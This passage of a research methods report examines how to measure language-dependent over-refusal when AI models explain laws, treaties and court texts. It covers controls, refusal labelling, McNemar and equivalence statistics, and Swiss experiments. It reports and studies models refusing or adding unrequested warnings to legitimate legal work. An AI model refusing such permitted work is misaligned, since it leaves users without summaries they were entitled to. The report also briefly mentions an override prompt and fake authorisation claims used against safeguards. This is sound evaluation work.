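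Answers in the provision's language are closer to normal use, while English answers are easier to score consistently but require the model to translate as well as explain. The tester could use the provision's language for the main test and repeat part of it with English answers. If a gap between languages disappears when all the answers are in English, the model may have trouble writing in the provision's language rather than reading the provision.

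Answer length also varies with language. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) found that answers to English prompts had about 52% fewer words in Norwegian than in English, but only 25% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The Norwegian answers therefore used more tokens per word. A token limit can cut off answers in some languages more than in others.

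Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut short 10% of one model's answers, and the share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, only 0.8% of Gemini's answers were cut short. An explanation of Article II shouldn't need that many tokens, but a generous limit has little downside.

### Controls

The controls help the tester find out why a gap appeared. Each one changes something other than the language.

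| Control | Example in French | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Official Article II and a machine translation of the English text | Whether the official wording affects refusals |
| Paraphrase | Official Article II and a reworded version | How much refusals vary with wording in one language |
| Harmless provision | Article II and Article XVII | Whether the grave content causes the refusals |
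| Repeated run | The same prompt several times | How much the model varies when nothing changes |

A machine translation is useful only if it differs from the official text. The Genocide Convention is famous, so a translation system may have learned the official French version and reproduce much of it. The tester should compare the two texts before using them. Using two translation systems would also help. Zhou and colleagues used only one and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of that system's translations.

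Paraphrases can test specific words as well as general sensitivity to wording. If a model refuses the Article II prompt more often in French than in English, the tester could replace *meurtre* with a neutral phrase for killing and leave everything else unchanged. If the gap then disappears, the word was probably responsible. Someone who knows the language and the law should check each paraphrase, because no legislature or treaty conference has approved it.

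The harmless provision should resemble Article II in form. Article XVII is a better match than Article XIX because, like Article II, it is a lettered list. It lists the notices that the UN Secretary-General must send to states, while Article XIX is a single sentence saying that the UN will register the treaty. If a model refuses to explain Article XVII in Russian, the descriptions of killing in Article II can't be the reason. The model may have misunderstood the text, or it may be reacting to the instruction or the treaty's title.

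The tester can subtract this background level of refusal in each language:

gap due to content = [R(grave, Russian) − R(harmless, Russian)] − [R(grave, French) − R(harmless, French)]

Suppose a model refuses 12% of grave provisions and 10% of harmless ones in Russian, and 3% and 1% in French. The gap between the languages on grave provisions is 9 points, but the difference between grave and harmless provisions is 2 points in both languages. The gap due to content is therefore zero, and the model is more likely to refuse treaty articles in Russian whether they are grave or harmless. Most treaties have plenty of procedural articles, so the tester can include as many harmless provisions as grave ones.

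Repeating a run can show that an apparent effect is just chance. In a pilot for the component-translation study, Gemini gave harmful answers more often when the harmful content was in Chinese than when the request was in Chinese. On one set of 38 prompts, the difference was 7.9 points in the first run and zero in the second.

A test with 40 grave and 40 harmless provisions, five languages, five instructions per language and five runs requires 10,000 answers from each model, not counting any machine translations or paraphrases. Collecting the answers is fairly easy, but it takes more work to find native speakers who can write 25 instructions independently and people with legal training who can compare 80 provisions in five languages.

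## Scoring the answers and separating language from noise

A tester has to label each answer before counting refusals. A labelling method that works better in English than in Italian can create an apparent refusal gap even if the model behaves identically in both languages. Chance can also create one, especially when a test covers many languages.

### Keyword lists

The simplest way to find refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbot safety, describes two alternatives, a classifier trained specifically to recognise refusals and a general-purpose model used as a judge.

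Keyword lists miss indirect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models, and the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Keyword matching can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a set of search patterns labelled half of 200 answers as refusals, more than human readers did. As an example of a false match, *sudoLLM* (2025) gives a reply that starts "I am sorry to hear about" the user's discomfort and then offers medical advice.

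Keyword matching is more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal when the answer is about a legal text. A faithful summary of a criminal law has to say that something is illegal or not permitted, so if those words are on the list of refusal keywords, the summary would be counted as a refusal.

Both kinds of error create a false gap if they are more common in one language. Suppose a model really refuses a share r of the provisions. If the method detects a share d of the refusals and wrongly flags a share f of the other answers, the tester will see

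observed rate = d × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose a model refuses 5% of provisions in both English and French. If the list catches every English refusal but only half of the French ones, because the rest are worded as polite suggestions to consult a lawyer, the observed rates are 5% and 2.5%. If the list catches every refusal but also wrongly flags 4% of the other French answers, the observed French rate is 8.8%. When refusals are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the observed rate more than missing half the refusals.

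The simplest check is to read the answers scored as compliant in the language with the lower refusal rate. Kucherenko and colleagues did this for Apertus, whose refusals rose much less in German than in French when the prompt mentioned a supreme court. The German answers did comply, so neither the keyword list nor the judge model had mislabelled them.

### Judge models

A judge model reads the whole answer, so it can recognise a refusal that uses none of the usual phrases. Researchers often measure its agreement with human readers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

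κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that get the same label from both labelers, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the keyword list scored 0.54 against the human labels, and a judge trained to detect refusals scored 0.80, about the same as the humans' agreement with one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a trained classifier beat phrase matching, 0.93 to 0.80.

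Judge models can be much less reliable outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports how often the judge model's labels differed from those of human readers in the joint exercise that tested two open models in ten languages. They differed for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or below in each of the other four languages, including English.

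These figures combine several kinds of label, but the Japanese team also counted refusals separately. Among 400 answers from one model, humans found 152 refusals and the judge found 67. For the other model, the counts were 224 and 150. The humans agreed with every refusal the judge found, so its errors on refusals only lowered the measured refusal rate. If the judge had scored English answers perfectly, the first model would have appeared to refuse 21 percentage points less often in Japanese than in English, even if it behaved the same in both.

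Part of the problem is that models decline differently in different languages. The exercise found that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid direct rejection because it would be impolite. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones explained first and declined later, and the judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start. In Swahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than the human readers did, yet it also missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A tester therefore can't assume that a judge will consistently overcount or consistently undercount refusals.

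Another experiment seems to contradict these results, but it used answers translated from English. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated the same English answers into five languages, including Farsi, and checked whether six judge models changed their labels. For answers to requests about violence and other obvious harms, each judge labelled refusals very consistently across languages, with scores between 0.86 and 0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But a translated refusal keeps its English structure, so the experiment shows only that judges can read Farsi well enough to recognise "I cannot" at the start, not that they recognise the refusals models write when prompted in Farsi.

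The best-known reliability study, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), reaches a less encouraging conclusion. It gave five judge models matched summaries, translations, dialogue replies and answers to questions in a total of 25 languages. All of them were correct, so a perfect judge would have approved every one. The paper reports an average agreement across languages of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. However, the averages of its published scores are lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no labels and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. On reading-comprehension questions, agreement between the judges' English labels and their Spanish and German labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics questions in Telugu, agreement was as low as 0.002.

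Those scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because kappa can be very low when nearly every answer has the same label. GPT-3.5 correctly approved 98% of the reading-comprehension answers, but its kappa was only 0.14. Refusals in a legal test will often be rare too. If two judges each find two refusals among 200 answers, with none in common, they agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa is about −0.01. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same pattern in requests for financial and other regulated advice, which the model hardly ever refused. One judge's labels matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00.

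For each language, a tester should report both how many real refusals the judge found and how many other answers it wrongly flagged, because neither number is enough by itself. To estimate these rates, people need to label a sample that includes plenty of refusals. Some researchers skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, includes a multilingual study that never checked its judge against humans.

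Using several judges helps only up to a point. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open models. The vote was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but on the reading-comprehension questions it scored 0.32, below the best single model's 0.36. A vote also can't fix a mistake that all the judges make, such as missing polite refusals.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) provides a better model for a legal test. Its judge labelled each answer as refusal, compliance or unusable, and a second judge relabelled 7,200 answers. For each of five Indian languages, a native speaker reviewed 320 labels. Agreement with the first judge was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements. Judge errors can therefore cluster on a few items. If a judge misreads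 the answers about one article of a treaty, running that article again will repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

### Human readers and unusable answers

Human readers can also create false gaps between languages, especially if different people read each language. In the joint exercise, one model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but the French reader thought the answer gave usable instructions and the English reader didn't. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

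Bilingual readers who label answers in both languages make this less likely. They shouldn't see the judge's labels, because they may simply accept them. The Japanese team recommends hiding the labels, although its own readers could see them, as could Garg's native speakers.

Readers and judges also need a category for answers that make no sense. In Dahir's Somali test, which had an "unclear" label for such answers, Qwen-2.5's refusal gap between English and Somali was 71 points. Among the answers clear enough to classify, the gap was only about 10 points (96% in English and 86% in Somali). Counting the unclear answers as refusals would make the gap disappear.

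Even the number of invalid answers can depend on the judge. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the same answers from Llama 3. Neither judge labelled any English answers invalid, but of about 315 Swahili answers, GPT-4o labelled 94 invalid and Haiku labelled 71.

Technical failures need their own category as well. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treated 18 empty responses from Gemini as missing data. The judge may also refuse, as Dahir's did for 34 of 800 answers. A script that counted those replies as refusals by the tested model would have been wrong 20 times, always in Somali. A judge could easily refuse in a legal test if it has to read descriptions of genocide or torture.

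### Rates, gaps and discordant pairs

Once every answer has a label, each provision falls into one of four groups. In this invented example, a model has to summarise 200 provisions in English and in Italian.

| | Refused in Italian | Answered in Italian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Answered in English | 24 | 164 | 188 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The refusal rate is 6% in English and 15% in Italian. Let b be the number of provisions refused only in Italian and c the number refused only in English. Then b = 24 and c = 6, and with n provisions:

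refusal gap = (b − c) / n = 18 / 200 = 9 points

share of discordant pairs = (b + c) / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs lean towards one language by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 170 provisions that got the same label in both languages, because they contain no information about which language the model refuses more often. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 30 = 10.8

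If language made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and one above 10.8 about 0.1% of the time.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. A common rule is to use the exact version when b + c is below 25, and with a computer there is little reason not to use it always. It calculates the coin-toss probability directly. With c as the smaller count, the p-value is

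p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For 24 and 6, p is about 0.001.

The test assumes that the provisions are independent. Ten nearly identical paragraphs from the Rome Statute's list of war crimes may all get the same response, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated provisions. Running 200 provisions five times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent observations either, so the tester can combine the runs into one label per provision and language, such as the majority label.

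### What happens when the divergent provisions go

Now suppose that bilingual lawyers compare the two language versions without seeing the model's answers, and mark 20 provisions as divergent.

| | All 200 | 20 divergent | Other 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused only in Italian (b) | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Refused only in English (c) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of discordant pairs | 15% | 80% | 7.8% |
| Refusal gap | 9 points | 60 points | 3.3 points |
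| Exact p | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

Without the 20 divergent provisions, the result is no longer statistically significant. They were a tenth of the provisions but accounted for two-thirds of the original gap, which weakens the claim that the model is generally stricter in Italian. The smaller sample alone does not explain the change, because removing these 20 provisions removed 16 discordant pairs, while removing 20 at random would have removed about three.

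This still doesn't show that the model treats the other 180 provisions equally in both languages. It refused ten only in Italian and four only in English, and the test now has much less statistical power to detect a real difference. With 14 discordant pairs, the split has to be at least 12 to 2 for the exact p to fall below 0.05. If the model's true tendency is still four Italian-only refusals for every English-only one, as in the full set, a test with 30 discordant pairs would detect it about 94% of the time, but one with 14 only about 45%.

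The result also doesn't prove that the divergences caused the refusals. The divergent provisions might deal with more sensitive subjects, and a model might be stricter about those in Italian regardless of the wording. To find out, the tester could reword the Italian provisions to match the English and repeat the test.

Excluding the divergent provisions affects only the explanation of the gap. The 14 Italian-only refusals among them are still over-refusals, and an Italian user would not get the summaries.

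### The noise floor

A discordant pair may just come from a provision that the model sometimes refuses in either language. If it refuses a provision 10% of the time in both languages, one English run and one Italian run will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). This noise adds about equally to b and c, so it doesn't favour either language on average, but it can make a model look inconsistent across languages.

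To measure the noise floor, the tester runs every prompt twice in each language and counts how often the two runs disagree. Suppose two English runs disagree on 6% of the provisions and two Italian runs on 10%. The noise floor is the average, 8%, compared with 15% disagreement between English and Italian.

The difference between these two numbers has a simple meaning. If the model refuses provision i with probability p_i in English and q_i in Italian, then on average

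disagreement between languages − noise floor = average of (p_i − q_i)²

The right side is zero only if the model is equally likely to refuse each provision in both languages. This measure can therefore detect inconsistency even when the refusal gap is zero. Here the excess is 7 points, so the model treats some provisions differently in the two languages.

Repeated runs capture only the model's randomness, though, and the wording of the request also affects the responses. The tester can give the model two Italian instructions with the same meaning and count how often the results disagree. If they disagree on 14% of the provisions, a 15% disagreement between English and Italian is hardly remarkable, because rewording the request changes the responses about as much.

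*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three runs per prompt. A single run matched the label from repeated runs 98.7% of the time when the model always chose its most likely next word, but 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. A tester can have the judge label the same answers twice to separate the model's instability from the judge's.

The tester should decide how to combine the runs before seeing the results. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot, Gemini answered two versions of 53 prompts, and its rates of harmful answers to the two versions differed by 5.7 percentage points in the first run and 11.3 in the second. When a prompt was counted as harmful if either run produced a harmful answer, the difference rose to 13.2 points.

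### Testing many language pairs

If a model treated all 24 EU languages identically, about 14 of the 276 language pairs would still be expected to have a p-value below 0.05, so reporting only the most striking pair would be misleading.

Holm's correction deals with this by testing the p-values in order from smallest to largest and stopping at the first failure. With ten pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. The original English–Italian result, with p at about 0.001, would pass with ten pairs but fail with 276, where the smallest p-value must be below 0.00018.

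The strict threshold makes small gaps hard to find, so a tester should choose a few comparisons in advance. If the tester compares only English with each of the other 23 languages, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0022, and the Italian result would pass again. A tester who has no particular pairs in mind can start with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions and tests whether the refusal rates differ at all. Garg and colleagues used it to compare five versions of each prompt, with Holm's correction for the 24 combinations of model and language.

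### Showing that two languages are alike

A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is consistent. A test with 20 provisions will rarely find a significant gap, whatever the model does. Zhou and colleagues detected no difference in quality between their translations, but they add that "this is not an equivalence test".

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap between languages is large enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. Before collecting any answers, the tester chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. The tester then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and concludes that the languages are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

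For the 180 provisions without marked divergences, the gap is 3.3 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 6.7. The interval includes zero, so the result is not clear evidence of a difference. With an equivalence margin of 5 points in either direction, it does not establish equivalence either, because the interval extends beyond 5. The test was too small to determine whether the languages differ by more than the margin.

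In a large test, a difference can be almost certainly real and still be well within the margin. If a model refuses 30 of 2,000 provisions only in Italian and 10 only in English, the exact p is about 0.002, but the gap is 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

The margin should depend on how often the model refuses. A margin of 5 percentage points may be acceptable if the model refuses 40% of the provisions in one language, but not if it refuses 1%, because it could then refuse six times as many in the other language. A smaller margin requires more provisions. If 8% of the pairs are discordant, a margin of 2 points requires about 540 provisions even when the observed gap is zero.

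A model can have equivalent refusal rates across languages and still refuse different provisions in each. To call a model consistent, a tester should also set a limit in advance on how far the disagreement between languages may exceed the noise floor.

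## Experiments on refusal with official and court texts

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that gives models equally authentic versions of the same law and counts the refusals in each language. Researchers have used such laws to measure accuracy, and other official texts to measure refusals. The two closest experiments use Swiss material. In one, models voted on referendums after reading the government's booklets, and in the other they extracted information from criminal judgments.

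### Studies that use the laws but don't count refusals

Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, came closest in their choice of texts. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 EU laws in each of six languages, including Maltese, and asked it to pick the right topics from a list of 567. It did about equally badly in all six, scoring between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1. They also had Llama 3.1 summarise EU laws and measured how much its wording overlapped with human-written summaries. The overlap score was 0.20 in French and 0.18 in English, but only 0.05 in Bulgarian and Greek.

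Refusals and poor summaries would both lower these scores, and the researchers didn't separate the two. Their software saves every raw answer, so someone with the files could look for refusals.

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) tests translation by comparing GPT-4o with the EU's own translation tool on JRC-Acquis. It adds a second collection from outside EU law because the EU tool had probably been trained on similar documents. Training data can also skew a refusal test, because a model trained on many English copies of a regulation but no Maltese ones may recognise it as a law only in English.

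### Voting on Swiss referendums

Before each federal referendum, Swiss voters get a government booklet that explains the proposal, sets out the arguments on both sides and recommends a vote. Barmettler collected the booklets for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and told nine models to answer only yes or no. Each booklet came in three lengths: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with the arguments for and against. The experiment produced 5,094 answers.

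The government publishes all four versions, so Barmettler only had to write the instruction in each language. But the booklets are official information, not law, and no rule gives their versions equal legal force.

Three models refused often, each in a different language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German items and 54% of the Romansh ones, but only 13% when given the full text. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused more often when given more text. It refused under 9% of the short items in any language, but 50% to 73% in French and 22% to 27% in German at the two longer lengths. Mistral Large refused 42% of the short Romansh items.

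Weak knowledge of a language can't explain all of these differences in refusal. Romansh has far less text for models to learn from than German, yet Mistral refused most often in Romansh, and Gemini refused much less often in Romansh than in German. Older chatbots also refused political questions at different rates across languages. Barmettler cites work by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh that found Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

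However, the refusal rates are less reliable than they look. Barmettler's software searched each answer for the words for yes and no, and coded any answer that was ambiguous or longer than one paragraph as a refusal. If Grok took three paragraphs to explain its vote on the full French text, that counted as a refusal. This may partly explain why Grok's refusal rate rose with the longer texts.

The software might also have missed a German "Ja" in reply to a Romansh prompt. A model could easily have replied in German, because the title and date of each vote stayed in German whatever the language of the booklet, so only the German prompts were entirely in one language. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the language of each part of a mixed prompt, and Barmettler reports the German line. But without a set of prompts with translated titles, no one can tell whether that line affected the results.

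The agreement figures cover eight models, because Gemini refused too often to include. They come from the short booklets.

| Model | Yes in Romansh | Yes in Italian | Yes in French | Yes in German | Same vote across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 46% | 48% | 48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 46% | 51% | 52% | 45% | 83.3% |
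| Grok 4.20 | 13% | 10% | 17% | 6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58% | 56% | 60% | 54% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 54% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 94% | 54% | 65% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 82% | 38% | 19% | 17% | 50.0% |

Barmettler left refusals out of the comparison, so "same vote" means that every answer the model gave was the same. A model that voted yes in three languages and refused in the fourth counted as consistent. This raises Mistral's score considerably. Mistral voted yes on 8 of the 48 referendums in German and on about 23 of the 28 it answered in Romansh. At least 15 of those Romansh votes must therefore contradict the German ones, so Mistral can have given the same vote in all four languages on at most 13 referendums, or 27%. The rest of its 50% "same vote" score comes from referendums it did not answer in Romansh.

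Barmettler ran each prompt once, so these figures can't be compared with how much a model's votes vary when the same prompt is repeated. Comparing prompts of different lengths provides a rough substitute. When only the amount of text changed, the models gave the same vote on 81% to 96% of referendums. Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek were about as consistent across languages as the least consistent model was across lengths, so their inconsistency may have little to do with language. Llama and Mistral were far less consistent across languages. They were also the only models for which McNemar's test found significant differences between languages. It found them in three language pairs for Llama, all involving Italian, and in four for Mistral.

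Barmettler found no sign that models vote differently in French because they have absorbed the politics of French speakers, whose cantons often vote differently from German-speaking ones. The models' German and French votes didn't differ more on the referendums that divided the cantons most, although a test with 48 referendums had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest link.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency may also be due to memorization. Its German votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and a model that has memorized the result will give the same answer in any language. Barmettler checked whether models matched the results less often for referendums held after their release, and found no significant drop. But for Llama and Command A, this check relied on only eight later referendums each.

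### Criminal judgments in three languages

Kucherenko and colleagues used material that is more likely to provoke over-refusal. They searched the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's database for criminal judgments that mention particular offences and split the facts sections of 200 of them into 1,652 paragraphs. They then asked four small open models to extract the key information from each paragraph in English, French and German.

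Each prompt was run twice, the second time with an opening sentence in which the user claims to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. That sentence was adapted from prompts used at a real supreme court. The table gives the refusal rates without and with it.

| Model | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
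| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

Without the sentence, which is part of the task instruction rather than the judgment, Llama refused 6.8 points less often in English than in German. With it, Llama refused 40.5 points more often in English. A tester who ran only one version would report the wrong direction for the other.

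The researchers tested whether the sentence raised refusals within each language, but not whether the languages differed from each other. The published rates allow a rough check of Llama's gap between English and German without the sentence. Llama refused about 311 paragraphs in English and 423 in German. The least favourable case for a real difference is that it refused no paragraph in both languages, which would make all 734 refusals discordant pairs. McNemar's statistic would then be

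(423 − 311)² / 734 ≈ 17

The statistic is far above the threshold of 3.84, but the gap may not be significant because the paragraphs aren't independent. Each judgment supplies about eight paragraphs on the same crime. If Llama responded the same way to every paragraph in a judgment, there would effectively be only 200 observations, and the statistic could fall to about 2. The correct value is probably between 2 and the original figure.

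### Where the three versions came from

The paper describes the paragraphs as aligned line by line but doesn't say how the team obtained each one in three languages. The court can't have supplied them, because it publishes each judgment only in the language of the proceedings, according to legalanthology.ch's *Multilingualism of Supreme Courts in Different Countries*. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's brochure says this is generally the language of the decision under appeal. Only the headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in leading cases, exist in German, French and Italian, and they leave out most of the facts. English isn't an official language of Switzerland.

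At least two of the three versions of every paragraph must therefore be translations, and all three are if the judgment was in Italian. DeepL almost certainly produced the translations, since Kucherenko's team say they used it on the prompts for their multilingual experiments.

The judgments are even further from equally authentic texts than the voting booklets are, because each judgment has an original, which is never the English version. Llama's higher refusal rate in German when no role is stated could mean that it is stricter in German. The difference could also arise because DeepL makes descriptions of violence slightly milder and the German paragraphs are more often the court's own words.

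The team could test whether translation affects refusals by sorting the paragraphs by original language. If Llama refuses German paragraphs more often only when the court wrote them in German, translation is the more likely cause.

### When the user claims to work for a court

Llama and Apertus refused more often when the supreme court sentence was added, and this result is easier to trust than the differences between languages. Within each language, the paragraph is the same with and without the sentence, so a poor translation of the paragraph can't by itself explain the increase.

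It is much harder to explain why the rise was so uneven. The team also tried the sentence on 1,000 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, again using DeepL for the French and German versions. The table compares the rise in refusals on those questions with the rise on the judgments.

| Model and language | Rise on harmless questions | Rise on judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 5.9 points | 50.2 points |
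| Llama, French | 30.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Llama, German | 36.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Apertus, English | 6.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Apertus, French | 23.7 points | 18.2 points |
| Apertus, German | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

For Llama, the order of the languages by size of effect reverses completely between the questions and the judgments. The sentence had its largest effect in German on the questions and in English on the judgments. An awkward German translation of the sentence can't explain both results, and neither can a general difference between languages in how Llama responds to lawyers. The effect seems to depend on the combination of language and material.

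The English result on legal documents is probably not due to chance, though. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, used only 30 real documents, and Llama's refusals rose from 3 to 16 in English but by just one each in French and German.

Apertus is more consistent, with refusals rising a lot in French and a little in German on both kinds of material. But its refusals also depend on how the sentence is worded. When the team reworded the sentence in English without changing its meaning, Apertus's refusals on 200 questions about sexual topics rose from 29 to 55. The team did not report a similar check in French, so the wording could explain the difference between French and German.

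*Defensive Refusal Bias* reports an effect in computer security similar to that of claiming to be a lawyer: models refused more often when users said they were authorised. The researchers tested 2,390 requests from students defending networks in a competition. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements while keeping the tasks the same lowered the first rate to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because people often invent them to get around safeguards. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

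Kucherenko's results give this explanation some support. Gemma and Apertus refused the English questions more often with the supreme court sentence than with a prompt that openly told them to ignore their content restrictions. But the sentence didn't increase Gemma's refusals on the judgments, and it had little effect on Qwen anywhere.

Wuhrmann and colleagues found the opposite effect with passages from the same court's criminal rulings. A one-sentence system prompt that described Llama 3.3 70B as an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the model's refusal rate. A longer prompt that explicitly permitted sensitive content reduced refusals less, but it did suppress warnings.

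The two results don't necessarily conflict. Wuhrmann's prompt assigns the model a role where an institution would normally configure it, while Kucherenko's sentence is an unverifiable claim by the user. The models also differ greatly in size. Half of Wuhrmann's 500 test prompts were ones that Llama had already refused or answered with a warning. Some of these would get a normal answer on a second attempt even without the role prompt, so if the baseline used the original answers, the prompt's real effect is smaller than it appears. Either way, a tester can't assume that mentioning a court has no effect.

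### Separating the languages within a prompt

Barmettler's and Kucherenko's experiments changed the language of the instruction and the text together. Wuhrmann's team varied these two languages separately, and also varied the language of the answer. For example, a request for a French translation of a German passage could be written in French or in German.

The researchers chose passages by content, not by whether a model had refused them, which avoids creating a false gap in refusals between languages. Three judge models compared 648 passages in pairs to decide which described more severe harm, and the researchers kept the 100 judged most severe. The courts had written 71 of these in German and 29 in French, and the other language versions were machine translations.

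The language of the answer had a large effect. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French, 5.4% into English, 4.6% into Italian and 1.9% into German. GPT-OSS-20B refused most often in Italian (9.0%) and least often in English (4.4%).

These figures show how easily a tester could attribute refusals to the passage's language when the answer language may be the cause. Llama refused 8.8% of German passages, 6.8% of English ones and 5.4% of French ones. The answer language alone could produce this order, even if Llama reacted identically to the passages, because German passages were never translated into German, the answer language that Llama refused least. Averaging the refusal rates for the three remaining answer languages gives about 7.9% for German passages, 6.7% for English and 4.0% for French. The result may therefore not replicate Kucherenko's experiment, although the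 smaller Llama tested there also refused most in German and least in French.

The team's best evidence comes from changing only the language of the instruction while keeping the passage and the answer language the same. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the language of the answer. A poor translation of the passage can't explain this, because the model saw the same passage both times. The instruction templates were also very short, such as "Translate the following passage into French", which leaves little room for differences in tone.

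This matters for a legal test because the most natural way to ask about a Finnish article is in Finnish. If the effect carries over to laws, such prompts will produce more refusals than English requests about the same article. Using English requests for some languages and requests in the language of the text for others could then create a gap in refusal rates.

Counting refusals also misses some differences that a court clerk would notice. Gemma 4 refused almost none of the translations, so its refusal gap is close to zero, but it added an unrequested warning to 41.2% of translations into English and to between 20% and 24% of those into the other languages.

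### What each experiment can attribute to language

The experiments also differ in how they collected and labelled the answers.

| | Barmettler | Kucherenko and colleagues | Wuhrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the language versions | Swiss government | Court originals, almost certainly with DeepL translations | Court originals with Grok-4.3 translations |
| Runs per prompt | One | One | Three |
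| Labelling of refusals | Search for yes or no | Keywords and a judge model | Majority of three judge models |
| Where the models ran | Through an online service | On the researchers' computer | Under the researchers' control |

Barmettler has the best texts and used the same booklets for every model. Gemini refused most in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh. If the German booklets were simply more provocative than the others, all the models should have refused more in German. The differences must therefore depend at least partly on the models or on how the yes-or-no search handled each model's answers. A particular phrase could still have triggered refusals in only one model.

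It is less clear that the models themselves refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a company may block a request before the model answers, or the answer afterwards. On one set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Barmettler reached the models through an online service, so Gemini's 98% could come from a filter on German political questions. The user would get no vote either way, but a researcher trying to fix this would need to know which part of the system to change.

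Kucherenko's team ran their models locally for this reason, so the refusals come from the models themselves. Their design supports the claim that a stated role makes Llama and Apertus refuse more in all three languages. It can't show that either model is stricter in one language than in another, because the text, its translation and the instruction change together. Wuhrmann's design can isolate the effect of the instruction's language, but its comparisons between passages in different languages depend on Grok's translations.

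A researcher could combine the strengths of all three by using Swiss federal laws. For *SwiLTra-Bench*, Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,200 of these laws in German, French and Italian, with about 128,000 articles in each language. They matched the articles using the structure of the government's web pages, so they didn't need software to guess which passages correspond. They built the collection to test translation, but its articles on violent and sexual offences could replace the court passages in Wuhrmann's design, and Grok wouldn't need to translate them.

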